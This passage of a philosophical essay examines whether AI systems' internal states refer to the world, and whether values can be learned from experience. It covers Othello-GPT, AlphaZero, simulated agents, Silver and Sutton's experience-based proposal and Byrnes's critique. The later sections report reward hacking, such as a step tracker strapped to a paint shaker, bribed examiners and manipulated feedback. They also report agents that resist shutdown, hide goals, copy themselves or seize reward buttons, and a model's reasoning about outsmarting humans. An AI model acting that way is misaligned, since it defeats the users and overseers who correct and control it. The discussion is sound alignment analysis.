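2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information. Learning can do the selecting as well as evolution.

The information condition is the easier one to meet. People write about a world that they perceive and act on, so patterns in their text carry information about it. A model trained on that text is connected to uranium only indirectly, but so are most people, who have only heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit one large difference, which is that a text-only model, unlike a person, depends on people for all its connections to the world.

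The selection condition is harder to meet because basic training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. If a text says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the correct prediction. RLHF can change this standard because the people who compare the model's answers are typically told to consider truthfulness, so they should prefer an answer that says "Canberra". Further training then strengthens the internal states that led to this answer. On this account, the states persist because they carry accurate information about Australia, and carrying it becomes their function. If they later contribute to the answer "Sydney", the model has misrepresented Australia, which is a different failure from predicting the wrong token.

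The model doesn't have to be accurate very often for its states to refer to the world. Prey animals raise many false alarms because missing a predator is worse than fleeing needlessly, but their alarm states are still about predators. The states of a chatbot that makes things up could likewise refer to the world, provided that training selected them for carrying information about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict many different sentences without memorizing each one. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers found internal states that recorded whether each square was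 empty or held the current player's piece or the opponent's. When they changed the state for a square from the opponent's to the current player's, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the network was using these states, and it plausibly acquired them because they helped it predict legal moves.

Unlike ordinary text, Othello has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining alone to produce reference only in limited domains.

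The account also has the odd result that connecting a language model to a robot does not always give the model new reference. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the model, so the model gains no new reference from the robot's body. RT-2's training does adjust the model to choose actions that achieve goals in the physical world, which could give its states new functions.

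*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that selection has connected these states to the wrong things. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning makes them represent human beliefs instead of the world. It adds that a system could still understand things competently without representing the world in this sense.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the raters' instructions ask for truth, and that depending on other people is a way of acquiring reference, not a sign that it is missing. A student whose teacher has a false belief about Napoleon may acquire a false belief about Napoleon, not a true belief about the teacher. But the history of the student's word "Napoleon" can settle whom it refers to, while the function account has to derive reference from what training selected. Suppose all the raters believe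 that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training will then favor "Sydney", and it is hard to see how the states behind that answer acquired the function of tracking the facts about Australia's capital. The objection seems right about mistakes that raters share. It is weaker where raters check answers against good evidence, and it has little force where a verifier runs code and the reward depends on what the code does.

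### A system that never met human text

So far, much of the explanation of how a system could refer to the world has depended on human writing. AlphaZero was trained without any, and the three accounts lead to different conclusions when we apply them to it.

AlphaZero can't inherit reference, because its internal states have no history of use in a speech community. If an engineer found a state that responds to threats against the king and labeled it "king safety", only the label would have such a history. The system could inherit reference only if it began learning from people's words, as Chalmers's talker does. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, by contrast, started as a language model, so it may have inherited some reference before it began setting its own tasks.

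The function account can still apply, with the reward taking the place of the raters. AlphaZero's training favored states that helped it predict who would win and choose good moves. A state that tracks threats to the king could persist for this reason, and it would then be about chess positions rather than monarchs, because nothing in training depended on monarchs. If the programmers had changed the rules so that losing one's king won the game, the same starting network would have acquired states with different functions.

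This makes reference depend on whatever the reward depended on, which may not be what the designers had in mind. If the sensor of Lambert's thermostat hangs beside a lamp, training selects states for tracking the temperature beside the lamp, although the designers wanted a comfortable room. Those states could successfully refer to that temperature while the system pursues a goal the designers did not intend.

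If conceptual role theory is right, AlphaZero, or a more capable system like it, would have concepts without any help from people. Whether those concepts match ours probably depends on the subject. Piantadosi and Hill note that a symbol means "and" if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for "true" and "false". A system could learn that pattern from any task that requires it, and so share our concept of "and" without having met anyone who uses the word. Numbers may work similarly. Piantadosi and Hill also describe AlphaFold, a network that learned to predict the shapes of single proteins. It was never shown a zinc ion, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. Something in the network seems to play part of the role that "zinc ion" plays for a chemist, although nobody taught it the concept.

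Postage stamps are less promising, because the role of a stamp involves payment, letters and delivery, and a system that has met none of these has nothing for the concept to relate to. Such a system might also have concepts that we lack. In a 2026 commentary on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that even language models, which learn from human text, may have internal contents that are partly or wholly "alien", because training rewards them for tracking whatever helps, and that need not match how people divide the world. A system trained without human text is even less likely to divide the world as we do.

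## What a system raised inside a simulation refers to

The trees in a simulated forest imitate real trees, whereas the chess pieces in AlphaZero's training don't imitate anything the program might meet later. An agent that has only met simulated trees might have a state that is about trees, about the simulator's data, or about nothing.

Hilary Putnam, who also devised the Twin Earth example, described a similar case in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). A brain has spent its whole life in a vat, connected to a computer that sends it the signals a body's senses would send. It has experiences just like those of someone looking at a tree. Putnam adds that every sentient being in this world has always been a brain in a vat, so nobody there has ever seen a tree.

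Putnam argues that when the brain thinks "There is a tree in front of me", it isn't thinking about trees, because nothing connects its use of the word to them. The word is closely connected to the image the brain experiences, the electronic impulses that cause the image, and the parts of the program that cause the impulses. Putnam leaves open which of these three the word refers to, but the brain's thought is true on any of them. Chalmers notes in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* that Putnam gives this point a single paragraph. Putnam's main aim was to show that the brain can't truly think "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "brain" doesn't refer to the kind of thing in the vat.

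### From a simulated forest to a real one

Suppose an agent learns to gather fruit in a simulated forest, without any human text. Each tree is a record in the simulator's memory that gives a position, a height and an amount of fruit. During training, the agent develops a "tree state", an internal state that activates whenever the simulator draws a tree in front of it. On Putnam's view, the state is about something in the simulator, because it has never responded to anything else. While the agent stays in the simulation, the state is usually accurate.

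The engineers then connect the agent to a robot in a real forest. When the robot comes to a beech, the tree state becomes active and the robot walks around the trunk. If the state is about simulated trees, it has misrepresented the beech as one of them, much as a traveler from Earth would be wrong to call the liquid on Twin Earth "water". Walking around the trunk doesn't show that the state represents the beech correctly, since the traveler could also drink and wash in the liquid while being wrong about what it is.

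Letting the agent converse with people raises a different problem. If a forester tells the agent that the trees are sick, and the agent starts using the word "tree", the word's history could connect it to real trees, as Luke's sentence connected him to Peano. But the agent's tree state has no such history. The agent would have to work out that the word and the state correspond, and it might then wrongly assume that the forester's trees behave like simulated ones.

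Real simulators also differ from Putnam's vat in that their builders have seen trees and may have used photographs of bark. A causal chain therefore runs from real trees to the agent's state. Putnam's setup excludes any such chain, so his verdict doesn't automatically apply. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's function account suggests that the chain isn't enough for the state to refer to real trees, because the reward depended on the simulator's records. Training would have favored the same state even if the designers had been badly wrong about trees.

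The state might instead refer to nothing. Chalmers points out that causal theories make a causal connection necessary for reference but not sufficient. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. A real chemical process caused them to use the word, but the word doesn't refer to that process, because the process is too different from what they had in mind. A causal theorist could say the same about "tree" in the vat.

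### Why structure alone does not fix reference

Shared structure might connect the agent's state to real trees. Trees in both the simulated and the real forest bear fruit and block paths, so the state fits the same pattern in each. Conceptual role theory suggests this answer, but the answer faces a problem that is almost a century old.

*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) responds to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

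Any collection with the right number of members can have any structure we like, because we can always choose a relation that holds between exactly the pairs we need. So if all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things there are.

Russell's defenders could insist on real relations and exclude arbitrary lists of pairs. Newman answers with an example of four events, one named with a Roman letter and three with Greek letters. A relation that links the first event to each of the others looks like an arbitrary list, but "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation that links the same pairs. This relation is trivial, but a rule that only important relations count would make importance a basic quality of the world, which Newman found absurd.

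The objection can also be read more narrowly. According to *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, if Russell meant that we know the structure of particular relations, rather than just that some relations have that structure, our knowledge is far from trivial. But we still wouldn't know which objects stand in those relations. The agent has the same problem. It could know a great deal about how trees relate to fruit and paths, but that wouldn't determine whether its knowledge is about real trees or simulated ones.

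Putnam's permutation argument applies a similar idea to words. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates the argument with three words and five things, but three things are enough. Suppose a forest contains only an oak, a boulder and a fox, and the fox is behind the boulder.

| Word | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "tree" | the oak | the boulder |
| "rock" | the boulder | the fox |
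| "animal" | the fox | the oak |
| "is behind" | holds only of the fox and the boulder, in that order | holds only of the oak and the fox, in that order |

On the first assignment, "An animal is behind a rock" is true because the fox is behind the boulder. On the second, it is true because "animal" applies to the oak, "rock" applies to the fox, and "is behind" relates the oak to the fox. "No tree is behind a rock" is also true on both assignments, and "A rock is behind an animal" is false on both.

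Every sentence in the vocabulary has the same truth value under both assignments. Let π be the rule that takes the oak to the boulder, the boulder to the fox and the fox to the oak. The second assignment applies a word to π(x) exactly when the first applies it to x, and it relates π(x) to π(y) exactly when the first relates x to y. Since π only rearranges the same three things, adding "not", "and", "some" or "every" can't make a sentence true under one assignment and false under the other. We therefore can't find out which assignment is right by learning more true sentences in this vocabulary.

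Putnam didn't believe our words are this indeterminate. According to a summary in the philosophy index PhilPapers, he wanted to show that metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is fully independent of how we think about it, leads to this absurd result.

The natural reply is that foxes, not oaks, cause us to say "animal". Putnam answered that we can reassign the word "cause" too. The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1984 that reference depends on which things actually stand in the causal relation, not on whether our sentences about causes come out true. Lewis's reply seems right, but it doesn't directly establish that the agent's tree state refers to real trees. If causes help determine what that state is about, we have to look at what caused it during training, and the immediate causes were records in a simulator.

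### Are simulated trees real?

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that someone who has always lived in a complete simulation has mostly true beliefs. If physicists discovered a layer of computation beneath electrons and quarks, we would conclude that tables are ultimately made of bits, not that there are no tables. He thinks someone who learned they had always lived in a simulation should conclude the same. They would also learn that someone created their world and that their mind lies outside its space and time, but neither discovery would imply that tables don't exist.

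*The Virtual and the Real* (Chalmers, 2018) argues that simulated objects are real digital objects made up of processes in a computer, not fictional ones. In the film *The Matrix*, Neo believes he has hair while his actual body lies bald in a vat. Chalmers says that Neo's word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which he does have, so his belief is true.

To answer Newman, Chalmers includes more in structure than a pattern of relations. He requires the properties involved to be natural rather than arbitrary groupings, and he includes causal relations and laws. A complete simulation copies these causal relations, so virtual germs really cause virtual disease. Chalmers makes the same point about photons in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds. Photons are whatever plays the role of photons in our physics, so if we are in a simulation, they are digital.

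This doesn't make the agent's tree state refer to physical trees. Chalmers says that, from the point of view of people outside a simulation, virtual hands are not hands. But he also thinks we and a simulated counterpart share part of the meaning of "hair", roughly "the hair-looking stuff around here". An agent with a similar concept of a tree could take that concept into a real forest. The concept might need a new reference, but the agent wouldn't have to learn from scratch what trees are like.

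How much a system could take with it out of a simulation depends on the simulator. Chalmers's main argument is about simulations that reproduce the physics of every particle. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that games and virtual reality always implement only part of their source material. A training forest might contain trees that never burn or drop a branch, and the agent's concept of a tree would then lack that part of a tree's role. Chalmers accepts that people in partial simulations can have false beliefs about whatever the simulation leaves out.

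His version of structure also includes relations to conscious experience, which the brain in the vat has and a fruit-gathering program may not. Replacing experience with the program's sensor readings would make this a different argument, which would need its own defense.

### When a word changes its reference

The agent may eventually stop being wrong about beeches. The philosopher Tyler Burge introduced a relevant thought experiment, slow switching, in 1988. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, a secret operative moves Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth while he sleeps, and Oscar doesn't notice. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O, so he is wrong about what comes out of the tap. As he keeps using the word around XYZ and talking about XYZ with the people there, it eventually comes to refer to XYZ. He can't detect the change by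 examining his own thoughts.

Chalmers makes a compatible claim about someone who entered a simulation yesterday and now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino. Their belief that they are in Las Vegas is false, because their idea of Las Vegas still refers to the city in the world where they have spent most of their life. The agent moves from a simulation into the real world, but the same reasoning suggests that its first judgments in the real forest are about simulated trees.

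Philosophers disagree about what happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes several options. The new concept may replace the old one, or Oscar may keep both and use the same word for each. He may acquire a concept that covers both liquids, or there may be no fact about which concept he is using. In the first days he would explain "water" with a mixture of examples, such as what he bathed in last week and what is in this glass. Jane Heal suggests the switch has happened once samples from the new environment that he remembers and can recognize set the standard for what counts as water.

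Her condition would affect AI systems differently depending on whether they keep learning. An agent that keeps no memories between sessions, and whose settings no longer change, can't build up a new set of standard examples. Years of walking past beeches might leave its tree state unchanged. An agent that keeps learning could make the switch, but some of its old beliefs might then become false. For example, "Trees never burn" may have been true of the simulated trees. If the agent has replaced its old concept, that stored belief is now about beeches, and the agent may have no internal sign of the error.

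### Caring about simulated people

Suppose the forest also contained simulated people, and the agent learned to care about helping them rather than about the points it earned. In the real forest, it meets a hiker with a broken leg. Whether its concern extends to the hiker depends partly on what kind of concept it has.

Chalmers thinks that "person" and "believe" don't shift their reference between environments as "water" and "tree" do. He says the same of "friend" and "action", because of the mental and causal concepts they involve. If the agent has our concept of a person, the hiker falls under it from the start, but the simulated people may not. Chalmers argues that simulated beings can matter morally as much as humans do, but only if they are conscious, and characters that follow a simple script presumably aren't.

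But his claim is about those who already have the concept of a person, and the agent's training doesn't show that it has acquired one. It has met only simulated people. Its concept might instead work like "water", with the simulated characters as the standard, so the hiker would only resemble the beings it cares about. Or the concept might cover anything that calls for help in a certain way, including a recording. The agent would earn the same reward with any of these three concepts if the simulator contains no cases that separate them, and engineers watching it there would see the same kindness.

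Long contact with real people could shift the concept toward them. Richardson's *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* describes slow switching as a process in which a person's concepts change to match those of a new linguistic community, which suggests that talking with people, as well as meeting them, could contribute to the shift. But the agent might add real people as a second category without caring about them equally, and we can't tell from the theory of reference whether it would.

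Even if the agent's concern extends to the hiker, it may have the wrong content. If simulated people reappear unharmed every time the engineers restart the simulation, the agent may have learned to relieve distress without learning that death is permanent.

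## The case for learning from experience instead of from people

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who supervised Silver's doctorate, think that learning without human text could be an advantage, although it has looked like a handicap so far. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that AI systems will come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and that the data from this experience will far exceed the human data that current systems use.

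The idea extends Sutton's short 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson" of AI research. According to the news site The Decoder, the essay argues that researchers keep trying to build their own intuitions into programs, but the biggest advances come from programs with little built-in knowledge that use huge amounts of computing power to improve themselves.

### What people cannot teach

Silver illustrates the limits of human data by imagining a language model in a society that believes the Earth is flat. Everything the model reads would reflect this belief, and people who rate its answers would mark "round" as a mistake. The model would probably still conclude that the Earth is flat, however well it learned to reason. An agent that could act and observe might discover that the Earth is round, for example by comparing the lengths of shadows in distant cities.

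A related weakness of human ratings is that people in RLHF usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgment. An expert can read a cake recipe and say whether it looks good, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more. Raters also can't reward a good strategy if they don't recognize it as good. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that measure consequences, such as exam results, error rates, profit or energy consumption. They call these signals grounded and say the world has plenty of them.

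The consequences of an agent's actions don't depend on what raters believe, so learning from consequences would help with the shared mistakes that are a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière's function account. But consequences do depend on the environment the agent acts in. If flat-earthers wrote a simulator, ships in it might sail off the edge, and an agent trained there would have strong evidence that the Earth is flat. The thought experiment therefore supports learning from the real world, but not the broader claim that learning from experience in general is better grounded.

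The argument is also strongest against pure imitation. A language model that trains on the results of running code or checking proofs already learns from some consequences, so it can go beyond what its human sources knew. One of Silver and Sutton's own examples is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

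### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver is now trying to do without the human proofs as well. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was leaving Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. It described him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who argued that no other method could produce an AI that surpasses human knowledge. According to The Decoder, the company's stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

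The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital co-led Ineffable Intelligence's first funding round. Its *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a plan with no pretraining and no human data, and calls the bet "genuinely contrarian". The round closed in April and raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, making it Europe's largest seed investment ever, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

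Three of the six cofounders Ineffable named in September worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. Kahn also points out that in reinforcement learning, the person who trains the system decides what earns a reward. A company that trains without any human text still has to make that decision.

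### A system that sets its own problems

Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero Reasoner learns without new human examples. A single language model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program p and an input i. A code executor runs the program in Python and rejects it if it fails. Otherwise, the executor records the output o = p(i). For example, if the program doubles a number and adds 3, and the input is 5, the output is 13.

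As the solver, the same model works out a missing part of such a set. It predicts the output from the program and the input (deduction), finds an input that would produce the output (abduction), or writes the program from examples of what it does (induction). Python checks the answer. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer in the right format −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1.

The proposer's reward depends on how hard the solver finds the task. The solver makes several attempts, and r̄ is the share that succeed. The reward is

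r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

With eight attempts, the proposer gets a reward of 0.5 for a task that the solver gets right four times, and 0.875 for one that it gets right once. The proposer gets nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves, because the solver would learn little from it. Zhao and colleagues say they want to favor tasks of moderate difficulty, although their formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver can only just solve. Finished tasks are stored, and each prompt to the proposer includes a few of them with an instruction to write something different. Training then updates the one model using both rewards, and the cycle repeats.

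Training in the loop also improved the model's performance on problems unlike its own puzzles. Two versions with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) were trained only on code, yet their average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on coding problems from people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. On coding and mathematics together, the best version scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of examples that people had selected.

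But the starting models had already learned from human text, and the larger ones improved more. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The loop may mostly bring out abilities the models had already learned from text, or larger networks may learn better from any training. Either way, the experiment doesn't test Ineffable's plan to start from nothing. AlphaZero comes closer, but it had the complete rules of a game.

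Like Lean in Schaul's example, the executor can't assess whether a result is worth having, and the value the proposer assigns to a task depends entirely on how difficult the task is for its other half. A loop like this could become extremely good at solving problems that no one cares about.

The executor also doesn't check the model's reasoning. A version built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying, which they called the "uh-oh moment". In their example, the model was inventing a difficult task and wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The rewards had nothing to do with humans, so the phrase probably came from the text used to train the starting model. The example is weak evidence of a hostile goal, but it shows that a program that checks only answers can leave alarming reasoning uncorrected.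 Zhao and colleagues call for safety-aware training.

### How users would steer the reward

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing a single signal, such as profit, wouldn't reliably do what its users want. They propose a reward function that adapts to each user. A neural network would compute the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish.

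The user would also say how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust how the network selects and combines the signals. The agent would learn to increase the reward, while the feedback tuned the reward function towards what satisfies the user. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data could in this way guide a large amount of learning without people.

In a podcast interview, Silver applied the idea to the well-known story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and covers the world with them. He said a system whose overall goal is human well-being would notice people becoming distressed and change what it optimizes. He added that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

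Silver has also suggested putting agents in simulations and watching how they treat weaker ones, which could reveal a brutal agent before anyone relies on it. An agent that treated them kindly would be as hard to interpret as the forest agent that helped simulated people. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* mentions that physical experiments take time, so an agent that has to learn from them can't improve too suddenly. This safeguard doesn't apply to an agent that learns in a fast simulator.

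The proposal still relies on people when the system gets its goals. A step counter is grounded in the sense that it responds to something physical, but the user wants fitness, and a high step count is only a stand-in for that. Human feedback would connect the agent's goal to the user's, so value grounding depends on how well that feedback works.

### Byrnes's objections

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably learn from experience. But he strenuously disagrees that they know how to make it do what people want, and he thinks their proposal would fail.

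He begins with two ways an agent can end up with the wrong goal. The first is specification gaming, where the reward function rewards something the programmers didn't intend. In the game CoastRunners, for example, a boat learned to collect points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. The second is goal misgeneralization. An agent judges a plan it hasn't tried by its learned forecast of reward, much as AlphaZero relies on its forecast v, and the forecast may be wrong in new situations. His example is people who refuse an addictive drug. They avoid it because of their learned judgment, even though it would be rewarding, and some take medication that stops it from being rewarding. We approve when people do this, but a programmer would be less happy if an agent edited its own reward function.

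Programmers currently handle both problems by watching what the agent does, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working and making money for years, until an agent is good enough at planning to treat being switched off as an obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to interfere could hide its goals and copy itself elsewhere.

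He then argues that such an agent would have no particular reason to be kind. People have innate social drives and language models inherit habits from human text, but an agent that learned only from rewards like these would have neither. If it behaved well, he would assume it did so to serve its other goals.

He then examines the proposal itself. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise endlessly. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Adding signs of distress and happiness gives it a reason to alter the people who show them.

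The two levels of learning don't reassure him either. He pictures a reward function with a hundred adjustable parameters, one for each signal, such as the user's body weight or a company's profits, and user feedback sets them. He calls the range of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because if every setting would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses among them.

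Finally, he considers some repairs:

- People could stop the agent from acting on its goals, but this sets them against an increasingly capable opponent.
- They could add a rule for every loophole they find, but the agent would look for the next one.
- They could reward only results within the next hour. This would weaken the motive for long schemes, and would also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive in the first place.
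- Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization might happen to cancel each other out, which he thinks unlikely.

Byrnes believes that a solution probably exists, perhaps a reward function that makes compassion rewarding in itself, but that nobody has found it.

His paint shaker example needs only an agent that can tell the tracker from the user's legs, not a superintelligence, and it shows exactly where a physically grounded signal stops matching what it stands for. The snake pit is a weaker argument on its own, because he supports its premise with examples of an agent that people can no longer stop. With a less capable agent, the user would find the tracker in the paint shaker and complain, and the change to the reward might well help. A lot therefore depends on how capable agents become before people find the mistakes.

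### Could people correct it in time?

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might concede that the sketch is incomplete but argue that alignment is a normal engineering problem, and that researchers will have time to work on it before agents can do irreparable harm. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem is solvable until someone solves it, so it's reckless to build the agents assuming that it is.

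Another commenter thought specification gaming might stop these systems from becoming dangerous. AlphaZero could train to superhuman strength because chess offers almost no way to earn the reward by cheating. Outside games, a million AI researchers rewarded for impressive papers might write papers that look good but don't work. Progress would then stall until people learned to specify what they want, and by then they might also know how to specify safe goals.

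Byrnes replied that this underestimates how easily people can judge results after the fact. Suppose an AI's owner has a reward button and tells the AI to earn a billion dollars. The owner can wait until the money is safely in the bank before pressing the button. No one has to define good business, and the method works until the AI can seize the button. He argued that it wouldn't work for alignment research, because the AI would be trying to convince people that it had solved the problem, and experts in the field have disagreed for years about which arguments are convincing.

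The case for judging by consequences seems limited to things people can safely try first, such as a cake they taste before deciding whether to make another. People can't try out a superintelligence before deciding whether its goals are safe, so they may have to prejudge the decisions that matter most.

Another reply was that human feedback would correct the agent while it was still weak. An agent that tried to bully someone into praising it would fail, receive a bad rating, and learn not to try again. Byrnes compared this to predicting that AlphaZero, having learned early on that losing its queen is bad, could never discover a queen sacrifice. A capable learner keeps exploring and may return to a strategy that failed when it was less skilled. He accepted that an agent that never stops learning will correct many of its wrong generalizations when it tries a plan and gets no reward. The dangerous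 cases are plans it can't undo and situations it has learned to avoid.

One commenter doubted that rewards alone could make an agent care about anything but its own reward. The commenter argued that people care about the world because evolution and culture shaped them, so an AI would have to get its values from some process outside its own learning. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that an agent rewarded whenever someone presses a button would probably come to want the button pressed. It might understand that it could also trigger the reward by breaking open the wall and joining the wires, but see no point in doing so, just as a person can understand what a drug does without wanting it.

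If he's right, an agent that learned only from rewards could have goals about things in the world. But his example is a goal about a button, and the person who presses it might matter to the agent only as a way to get it pressed.

### Sutton's doubts about simulators

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they present the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only have an approximate picture of it and has to keep updating that picture. They call synthetic data, meaning training material that computers generate, "a big mistake".

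Their main goal is an agent that never stops learning. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton says this problem is "totally curable".

The hypothesis divides people who agree that AI should learn from experience. Silver's best-known successes came in games, which a computer can reproduce exactly, and his proposal for observing how agents treat weaker ones relies on simulation. Sutton thinks a simulator always leaves out most of the world, including things its builders don't know they left out. His criticism seems to apply to the Absolute Zero Reasoner too, since it writes all its own tasks, although the results it gets from Python are real.

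Sutton's approach looks better for symbol grounding, because an agent that keeps learning could switch from referring to simulated trees to referring to real ones. But it makes safety testing harder. If the agent has to keep changing after it leaves the simulator, any test of how it treated weaker agents there was done on an earlier version of it.

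## The case that values can be learned only inside human practices

An agent can learn from the world that a fall breaks bones, but not whether pushing someone was cruel. One tradition in philosophy holds that words like "cruel" have correct uses only because people apply them together, challenge one another and give reasons. On this view, a learner would have to take part in this practice to acquire the values involved, and couldn't get them from sensor readings or scores alone.

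### How to continue a series

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who trains a pupil to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, using only numbers below 1000. When the teacher asks the pupil to continue from 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that this continues the series in the same way.

The examples don't contradict the pupil, because finitely many examples always fit many rules. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule 2n, but they also fit

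2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

for any value of c, because the added part is zero for the first four numbers. The fifth number is 10 + 24c, which is 10 if c is 0 and 34 if c is 1. With the right c, it can be any number at all.

Merrill and colleagues' Python programs posed a similar problem, but they had a right answer that the learner couldn't find. Wittgenstein asks what makes one continuation right. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened the question with the example of someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Perhaps by "plus" they meant "quus", which gives the usual sum for such numbers and 5 for everything else. Their past answers fit both. If they once told themselves to count two heaps together, the same question arises about what they meant by "count". Their tendency to give a certain answer doesn't settle what they meant either, because people also tend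 to make mistakes.

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that correctness depends on a community whose members check one another. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this to language models, arguing that a machine can produce sums that match the rule of addition without following the rule, because following it requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct one's answers and demand a justification for them.

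An obvious objection to Kripke's appeal to the community is that communities are finite too. People have only ever added finitely many pairs of numbers, and strange rules fit that record as well. Philosophers still disagree about whether Kripke's solution works and whether it was Wittgenstein's. Either way, a learner that has run out of examples needs something outside itself to correct its mistakes. A code executor can do this for arithmetic, but only people can do it for a word like "cruel".

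Suppose a learner has heard people call three things cruel: a boy pulling the wings off flies, a guard taunting a prisoner, and an owner leaving a dog in a hot car. "Causes visible suffering to something weaker" fits all three, and so does "does what onlookers would object to". But people would also call it cruel to give a lonely man false hope for fun, which the first rule misses because he looks happy, and to torment someone in front of a cheering crowd, which the second misses because the onlookers approve. "Causes suffering without a good reason" does better, but only because it leaves the difficult part, deciding what counts as a good reason, to the learner's judgment.

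Fenoglio goes further, holding that no behavioral test could show that a machine belongs to the practice, because belonging is a social position and not a skill. Others can hold members to what they say and sanction them for it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. This account may be the right way to think about who is responsible for a chatbot's advice. But whether an excluded machine will misapply "cruel" matters more for safety, and the account doesn't predict that it will.

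### Do cruel acts have anything in common?

Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, said that the world guides our use of such concepts and that they guide our actions. Not every bad act is cruel, and an act's cruelty is usually a reason not to do it. An engineer might try to separate these two parts by giving a machine a neutral description of cruel acts and an instruction to avoid whatever fits it.

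John McDowell argued in 1981 that no neutral description covers exactly the acts that people call cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his reasoning. If there were such a description, someone could use it to apply the word correctly in new cases without understanding what people have against cruelty, and McDowell thinks nobody could do that. He imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't share its outlook. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who can't even imaginatively enter into the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" might memorize every past use of it and still not know whether the insiders would apply it to a new dance.

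The underlying claim, known as shapelessness, is that nothing unites cruel acts as a category except their cruelty. A beating, a sarcastic remark, a silence and a carefully chosen gift can all be cruel. This claim is stronger than saying that we lack the words for what they share. Chemists found that all water is H₂O, but shapelessness implies that cruelty has no hidden common feature like that to find.

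The main reply is that people learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that they could do this only if they picked up some pattern in the examples. We may be unable to state the pattern, just as we can recognize a friend's walk but be unable to describe it.

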